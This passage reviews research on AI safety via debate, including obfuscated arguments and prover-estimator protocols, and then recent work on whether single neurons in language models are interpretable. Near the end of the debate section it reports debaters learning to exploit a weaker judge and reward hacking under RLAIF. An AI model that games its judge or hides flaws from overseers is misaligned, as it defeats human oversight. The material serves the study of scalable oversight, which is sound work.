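3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss.

After training, users can take the answer from the first step and skip the debate.

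"AI safety via debate" (2018) gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point in a line of argument that two capable opponents have chosen, rather than weigh every fact about both places.

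Irving and colleagues hoped that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to keep the whole story consistent while an opponent needs to find only one weak point. If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training should find it. They said only experiments could settle whether lying is harder in any particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) supported its proposal with a result from complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can handle the class of problems called NP. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

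A judge can settle a debate about how many primes there are below a billion without counting them. Suppose one debater, Alice, states the total and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

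In the proof, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong half by counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues called such results "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" (2018) used images because language models were still too weak to debate. The judge, a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two agents arguing for different digits chose the pixels.

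### One error in a hundred steps

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described debates in which people played every role. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. A new rule let the opponent ask the debater's teammate, who had not seen the later rounds, about the statement. But Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can find.

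Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. If Bob knows where the error is, he can point to the half that contains it, then the quarter, and reach the faulty step in seven rounds. If neither of them knows, Bob has to guess, and in about 99 of 100 debates the judge examines a correct step.

If all 100 steps are correct and Bob is the liar, he can claim that there must be an error somewhere but that he doesn't know where. The judge hears the same two speeches as before and again examines a correct step. Telling the two situations apart with 95% confidence would take about 300 such debates. Reading all 100 steps would take less work, but nobody can do either with an argument of 100 million steps.

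Barnes and Christiano described how to build these arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and finding out which requires determining whether A is true. The debater can split each assertion in two in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds, there are 128 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

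In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate, for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments looked similar because they were also long and a single mistake could often invalidate them. A judge therefore sometimes had to be at least 99% sure of one small point to side with the honest debater.

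An expert debater may be right to distrust an opponent's argument but unable to show the judge what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano accepted that experts can often justify 90% confidence in an answer, but an expert's confidence may rest on years of experience that no step-by-step argument conveys to a layperson.

They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with an argument short enough to write out and check. They also allowed for longer arguments that still hold despite a few errors. They called the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation" and noted that Irving and others had raised it in general terms years before.

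### How much work it stopped

Work on debate declined somewhat but was far from abandoned. Barnes and Christiano turned from experiments with human debaters to studying when people can trust what a model has learned from data. Iterated amplification, a related method that splits hard questions into easier ones, also faced the problem of obfuscated arguments. By 2023 some readers of the alignment forums thought interest in both methods had waned outside OpenAI, and suspected that this problem was the reason.

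Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment research in 2023, wrote that he did not understand why many people had changed their minds so much about debate, since he had never expected it to scale indefinitely. He guessed that researchers had tired of toy tasks and human-only experiments while language models were still too weak to do much more than write critiques. Christiano still considered obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle to scaling debate, but he did not think they were a major factor in most people's choice of research.

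Publications from the period suggest that work on debate continued, so "revival" describes the theory of debate better than debate research as a whole. In January 2021, after reading about a problem with the approach, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo called debate probably the most exciting direction in the field. Researchers ran more debates with human participants in 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic published a progress report on debate in November 2023. Governments have since become involved. The UK AI Security Institute was offering grants of up to £200,000 for alignment research in 2025, and its Australian counterpart collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

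### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave the first theoretical answer, which was to drop the shortcut and have a debater write out every step. In the 100-step example, Bob works through all the steps, finds the wrong one and shows it to the judge. With 100,000 steps, Bob has more to do, but the judge still examines only one.

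In doubly-efficient debate, both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. In their example of a contract drafted by AI, a human rater would read a small, fixed number of sentences. They also extended the result to judges whose answers vary at random, and checked that proof in Lean.

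This approach prevents obfuscation only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that anyone who can check every step does not need a complicated debate. Debate was originally attractive because two debaters could settle a question by examining only a tiny part of an argument too large for anyone to write out.

### A prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restored the shortcut by changing what each side has to do. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and tries to justify it. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find her mistake:

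1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the current subclaim is true.

Alice gains if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she predicted and loses if it is wrong in the other direction. The larger the error, the more she gains or loses. She also starts with a reward for agreeing with Bob's estimate of her main claim. Each round, the protocol checks whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous one, so he cannot contradict it undetected.

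In the earlier example of a false conclusion with one hidden error, the 100 steps become 100 subclaims. Bob says that the conclusion is false and gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. If Alice replies that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is correct and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. To do better she would have to know where the error is, so the hidden error no longer helps her.

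The difficulty is that an honest Alice scores hardly higher than a dishonest one would. Suppose all 100 steps are correct and necessary. A dishonest Bob can still say that the conclusion is false because one step is wrong, though he cannot tell which. He again gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. Alice can prove him wrong every time, but only by 0.01, although he has denied a true conclusion outright.

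Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a stable argument. Roughly, an argument has stability ρ if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the chance that the conclusion holds by at most

ρ × ε

A small ρ means that small errors in the parts do little damage to the whole.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all necessary | 1 | 100 |
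| A majority of 99 studies, with 50 in favour | 1 | 50 |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 66 in favour | 17 | About 4 |

In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover can provably guarantee herself a minimum reward against any estimator if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. For any strategy a dishonest prover adopts, some estimator with comparable computing power provably keeps her average reward close to zero, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol can therefore fail to reward a true answer, but it does not reward obfuscation.

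The second guarantee has practical limits. It holds on average over many questions, and the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits have to be small. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the right answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the estimator some other way. Irving explained in a discussion of the paper that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. If she were a much stronger model, she might find errors that he could not estimate.

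An early version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the paper's definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

### Fragile arguments are still a problem

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the paper for other researchers. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think the result should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods of this kind. She called the paper's title a bit misleading and thought the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. She had always seen the problem as how to accept good arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every suspicious argument.

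She seems right, and Irving agreed with her. He and Brown-Cohen had written in the summary that their paper did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They showed that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. That condition is plausible for a claim about a drug's effects, but much less so for a long contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions, or for a mathematical proof that needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and using debate for the rest, which looks more practical now that AI can write such proofs in bulk.

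*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her when most do not, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so a random pick from the 66 finds a wrong one about a quarter of the time. With three levels of argument, the chance of finding an error is about 1 in 64, while reading everything would take 970,299 checks. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does.

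The same paper proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. An argument with stability ρ and d levels needs a number of queries proportional to ρᵈ. For the 100 necessary steps, that is on the order of 100 queries, so no such protocol can take much less work than reading the argument.

Theorists have therefore avoided the obstacle by assumption. Dishonest debaters can no longer gain from obfuscation, but honest debaters with fragile arguments are in about the same position as in 2020, and an impossibility theorem now explains why. The theorem does not rule out every approach, because its proof gives Bob no way to locate an error except by querying human judgement. Barnes had hoped for a protocol that recognises when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where an error would be, as mathematicians often do with a proposed lemma.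 Li and colleagues also leave open whether Bob's own problem-solving ability could help him overcome the limit.

### Experiments with language models

Most experiments test only whether listening to a debate helps a judge. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate helped judges in a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which people debated questions about long stories that the judges could not read. It also helped in a similar 2024 test by Akbir Khan and colleagues, which used language models as the debaters.

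Hiding the text from the judge gives the debaters an artificial advantage, because they can quote from it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested debate on tasks without hidden information. Debate still beat consultancy on every task, but the results were mixed against a judge answering alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges and several language models. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and each had two possible answers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Every judge answered before and after reading the debate. By design, about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

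| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Answering without the text | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Answering without the text | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Before the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Before the debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
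| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Before the debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy did not help the human judges, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups of people cast weighted votes after a debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining judges significantly helped the two language models. The contrast between people and models is probably less stark than the paper's title suggests, because the models started at about 85% and had less room to improve, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance.

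Whether debate helps seems to depend on the judge's ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate outperformed consultancy in code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain capability level. Debate helped, for instance, when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged.

Researchers have also begun to train models by debate, as the 2018 proposal intended. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model does the rating. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing what the developers wanted. They also mention a 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved answers to mathematics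 problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

The DeepMind team gives debate a narrower role than it had in 2018. In a post about the paper, the team says it expects AI judges to provide much of the reward in future training, and it wants debate to make their verdicts as accurate as possible, which is useful even if some true answers never win. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

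These accuracy figures are weak evidence about obfuscation, because a debater with 300 words has little room to hide one error among 100 steps. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original proposal had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem, and he hoped to see datasets built to provoke it. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and asked experimenters to aim for very high reliability instead of a statistically significant gain over a baseline. The human judges who read a debate in 2026 still chose the wrong answer of two 42% of the time.

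## Reading single neurons, 2020–2026

Researchers who want to read a model's internal activity directly must choose a unit to read, and the neuron is the obvious choice because a network is already divided into neurons. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 showed that some neurons have a clear meaning. But by 2023 most interpretability researchers had concluded that neurons generally do not, and had turned to substitutes that they had to train separately. In late 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

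### The neuron for cats and cars

In the 2020 article that introduced circuits, Olah and colleagues also reported a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. These neurons make explanations ambiguous. If an explanation involves 20 neurons and each has two possible meanings, there are about a million ways to read it.

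Olah and colleagues published a circuit that seemed to show how neurons come to respond to unrelated things. One neuron detected cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the weights spread this signal over several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. The researchers suggested that this saved space because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot, so one set of neurons could handle both. A later layer could then recover the car from the combination of neurons.

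### Three concepts in two neurons

This idea became the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Suppose a network has only two neurons to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a piano. If their outputs can be negative, the network can give each concept its own pattern: (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a piano. To check for one concept, a later neuron multiplies each output by the matching number in that concept's pattern, adds the results and turns a negative total into zero.

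| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat check | Car check | Piano check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Piano | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a picture of a cat, the car check gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes zero, as it should. But neuron 1 outputs −0.5 for both cars and pianos, so someone who looked only at that neuron could not tell a car from a piano.

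As the last two rows show, two concepts together produce weak readings, and all three cancel out. This hardly matters if the concepts are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any of them have more than one. If each appears independently in half of all pictures, half of all pictures have at least two, and the scheme is useless.

In September 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which researchers trained tiny networks on invented data. When the concepts in the data were rare enough, the networks learned to represent more concepts than they had neurons, which is called superposition. This showed that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the neurons of large networks. The researchers wrote that their best check was whether the toy models fitted what people had observed about polysemantic neurons.

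*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but the reverse does not hold, so finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. Suppose two neurons store only two concepts, with the pattern (1, 1) for a cat and (1, −1) for a car. Both neurons respond to both concepts, although the network had room to give each concept its own neuron. Adding the two outputs recovers the cat, and subtracting the second from the first recovers the car.

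Superposition made the study of single neurons look pointless as well as difficult. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata compares a network in superposition to a knot. The network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which ones share a neuron reveals almost nothing. Researchers would have to untangle the concepts before they could study anything.

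### The scores of 2023 and the move to sparse autoencoders

Two measurements from 2023 appeared to confirm this. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A rater read text that activated each neuron in a sample and scored how well he could explain the neuron on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it.

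OpenAI automated this work with GPT-4, which read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and wrote a description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the description by comparing the prediction with the real activity. According to Cammarata, who started the project, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 failed to find it.

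The substitute was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers record the activity x of one layer, a list of numbers, while the model reads a large amount of text.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of features, f = max(0, W(x − c) + b), where W, b and c are learned.
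3. A decoder rebuilds x by adding up dictionary entries, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the following total as small as possible:

(error in the rebuilt x)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term penalises active features, so most of them stay at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-neuron example, a successful sparse autoencoder would learn the three patterns as its dictionary. Given (−0.5, 0.87), it would output 1 for the car and 0 for the others.

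In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median feature scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0 on the same scale. In 2024 the company extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main models. Later tests of sparse autoencoders disappointed some of their supporters, but the method is still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new version from June.

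Sparse autoencoders have drawbacks that studying neurons directly avoids. Researchers must train one for each layer they want to read, and the rebuilt activity never quite matches the original, so some of the model's behaviour is left in an unexplained error term. The sparsity penalty can also distort the dictionary. If pictures of cats sitting on cars were common, writing (0.5, 0.87) as a cat plus a car would incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single entry for "cat on car" would incur only λ. Training may therefore produce the merged entry even if the model treats cats and cars separately.

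### Circuits made of neurons

Some researchers kept studying neurons throughout this period, but few used them to trace circuits in language models. In November 2025, the research lab Transluce released work that used neurons this way, and a version later appeared at a leading machine learning conference. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for one narrow task.

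The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. Given "The athlete that the managers", for example, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, should prefer "like" to "likes". Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept those at the top and fixed all the others at their average activity. They then calculated

faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with nothing) / (lead with the full model − lead with nothing)

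where the lead is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model's lead is 4, the lead with nothing is 0 and the lead with the circuit is 3.8, faithfulness is 95%. The researchers also ran the reverse test, which removes the circuit and leaves everything else. A good circuit should take nearly all of the lead with it.

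About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to come close to a perfect score on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers had treated the entries of each layer's output vector as its neurons. That vector is the sum of contributions from all the neurons in the layer, so each entry mixes them, and nothing in the design encourages a single entry to mean anything. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own outputs, before they were added together, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

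A better method of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages many slopes, which is slow and noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead froze the model's nonlinear steps at their values for the current input and calculated each slope once. They used this frozen version only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the unaltered model.

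They also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the strength of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions.

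The interventions are good evidence that these neurons do what their descriptions suggest. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions were meaningful, so the diagram leaves out 234 others. One of the three neurons in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", which fits Austin only loosely. Intervening on the group for the general idea of a state did not change the model's top answer.

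### Cammarata's second look

Transluce had shown that neurons could compete with sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, who had worked on both the 2020 circuits and the 2023 scores, went further and argued that the original evidence for superposition was wrong. By then he had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company.

He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, as Newsroom America reports in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026). He also withdrew his interpretation of the circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons. If the network stored the feature there, some later neuron should respond to the combination and recover it, but none does. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. Much of the field had therefore generalized from a single example that had been misinterpreted.

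Cammarata's best evidence came from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer had been easy to interpret. He kept the same size and training data but added later design improvements that other researchers had invented to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron because they lack space, the smallest versions should have the most confusing neurons. Instead they had coarser ones, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions used several. This was a fair test of the superposition hypothesis, and the result counts against it, at least for image networks of this design.

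Cammarata proposes "recursive generalisation" to explain the remaining odd neurons. During training, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, but someone who saw only the final examples would call the neuron polysemantic.

For language models he estimated how many neurons have one main job. In most current designs, a neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, and outputs

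g × s(g) × u

where s is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The first sum works as a gate. If g is 4 and u is 2, the output is about 7.9, and if u is −2 it is about −7.9. If g is −4, the output is close to zero for either value of u. A neuron can therefore mean one thing when its output is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two ends poles and judges them separately, which is reasonable because the sign shows which meaning applies.

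He estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis.

The word "related" is the weak point, because a person with some ingenuity can find a connection between almost any two things, and recursive generalisation makes this easier. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, illustrate the danger with a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that responded to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, like the saliency maps that failed the sanity checks, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, so a plausible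 description of a neuron proves little until it predicts something.

### Goodfire's tests

Goodfire published such predictions in November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this type of model, each layer contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

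The researchers first asked how many neurons matter for each token. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range.

They then let AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

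- A second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its output with a simulation based only on its description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- Agents used descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

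The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "places in America" would distinguish text about Colorado from most random passages, but not from text about Utah. High accuracy can also come with many false alarms. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the second model is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, it raises about 50 false alarms for each correct detection. The simulation is a harder test, since a vague description would lead to wrong predictions of how strongly the neuron fires, and 73% is a respectable result.

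Tigges and colleagues make a weaker claim than the title of Cammarata's essay. They write that most neurons have a single or dominant role, and that some are "genuinely polysemantic". Their examples include a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. Like Cammarata, who is a co-author, they work for a company that stands to gain from the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the head of OpenAI took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

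### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working outside Goodfire in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar view later that month by looking at the other end of the neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* began with three reasons people had given for abandoning neurons: a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, the meaning of the activity seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be scattered across many neurons.

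Shone and Dunlap studied how a neuron's firing affects a language model's output, whereas most earlier studies examined what makes a neuron fire. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

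One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a clear case of polysemanticity. An automatic description based on when it fires does not mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally had something to do with the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

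The 1% figure is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The John neuron still does, and its firing alone does not show which John the model is representing. The figure also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise corrupts some of the averages used to build it, and offer an improved version.

### How many neurons each token needs

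Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The group measured how many neurons it had to keep per token in each model to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token.

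| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Looking through the 286,000 neurons behind a single token, at one second each, would take a person more than three days without sleep. An AI agent could do it much faster, but somebody would still have to interpret the result.

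The comparison puts large models at a slight disadvantage. They predict better, so their loss starts lower and a 2.9% rise allows a smaller absolute increase. The result does not conflict with Transluce's 200 neurons, because those were enough to choose between "like" and "likes", whereas this test requires preserving nearly everything the model does.

The same study gives two reasons to doubt Goodfire's measurement. Goodfire left untouched the one expert that is active for every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the limit.

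The other doubt is that a neuron in an expert may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens that reach it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

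### Thresholds and test texts

A neuron can seem to represent one concept or several related ones, depending on whether people count its weak activations. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that activates strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. He accepts that his 90% figure depends on such choices, and he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

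Ignoring weak activations is safe for describing what a model usually does but riskier for safety work, because the loss is an average over all tokens and can hide large increases on a few of them. A rise of 2.9% could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or that the loss nearly quadruples on one token in a hundred and stays the same on the rest.

The choice of text matters for a similar reason. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) observes that people wanted interpretability to anticipate behaviour nobody had yet seen. Success on ordinary documents is weak evidence that a method can do this. The post proposes testing on prompts that contain a new pattern to learn, gibberish, strings known to make models malfunction, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also proposes a sensible minimum standard: an explanation should reveal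 more about what the model will do than the prompt does.

### Better tools or cleaner networks

Researchers called about 2% of neurons interpretable in 2023 and about 90% in 2026. The figures come from different models, methods and definitions, so the difference does not measure progress in any one of them. Other comparisons can partly separate the causes.

When researchers re-examined the same network, their findings changed because they had better tools. Cammarata's reading of the neuron for cats and cars changed between 2020 and 2026, although the neuron was the same. Transluce's circuits became 100 times smaller within one model when the researchers measured a different set of numbers. Some tools also had defects. One made the *Titanic* neuron appear to have unrelated functions because it used only the text before each token, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would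 be "boat".

The retrained InceptionV1 is the clearest evidence that design matters, because its size and training data stayed the same. When Cammarata retrains the original design, its deep layers are still messy, although he finds that even the worst neurons spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. Older networks may therefore deserve some of their reputation for messy neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Combinations of neurons that capture the main patterns in its activity did better.

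The effect of design is less certain for language models. Arora and colleagues suggest that gates let a network hold more concepts without mixing them, and that mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity directly. Both are plausible, but the router result shows that experts may appear clean partly because the router sorts the tokens. The designers of these models also weren't trying to make them readable. Researchers who are can force most weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* finds that this makes models less capable as well as more interpretable.

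An obvious next experiment is to apply 2026 tools to the models studied in 2023. If most neurons in GPT-2 XL turned out to have a single function, the low scores would have been due mainly to the methods used then.

### From neurons to behaviour

Several prominent researchers accept much of this but think it changes little. Newsroom America collected their reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update on the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood.

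Their complaint is a strong one because listing what each neuron does does not explain what the model is doing. Transluce's method needed 257 neurons for a question that takes two steps of reasoning. An agent that works on a program for hours produces many thousands of tokens, each of which depends on earlier ones. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them. Cammarata grants that researchers do not yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

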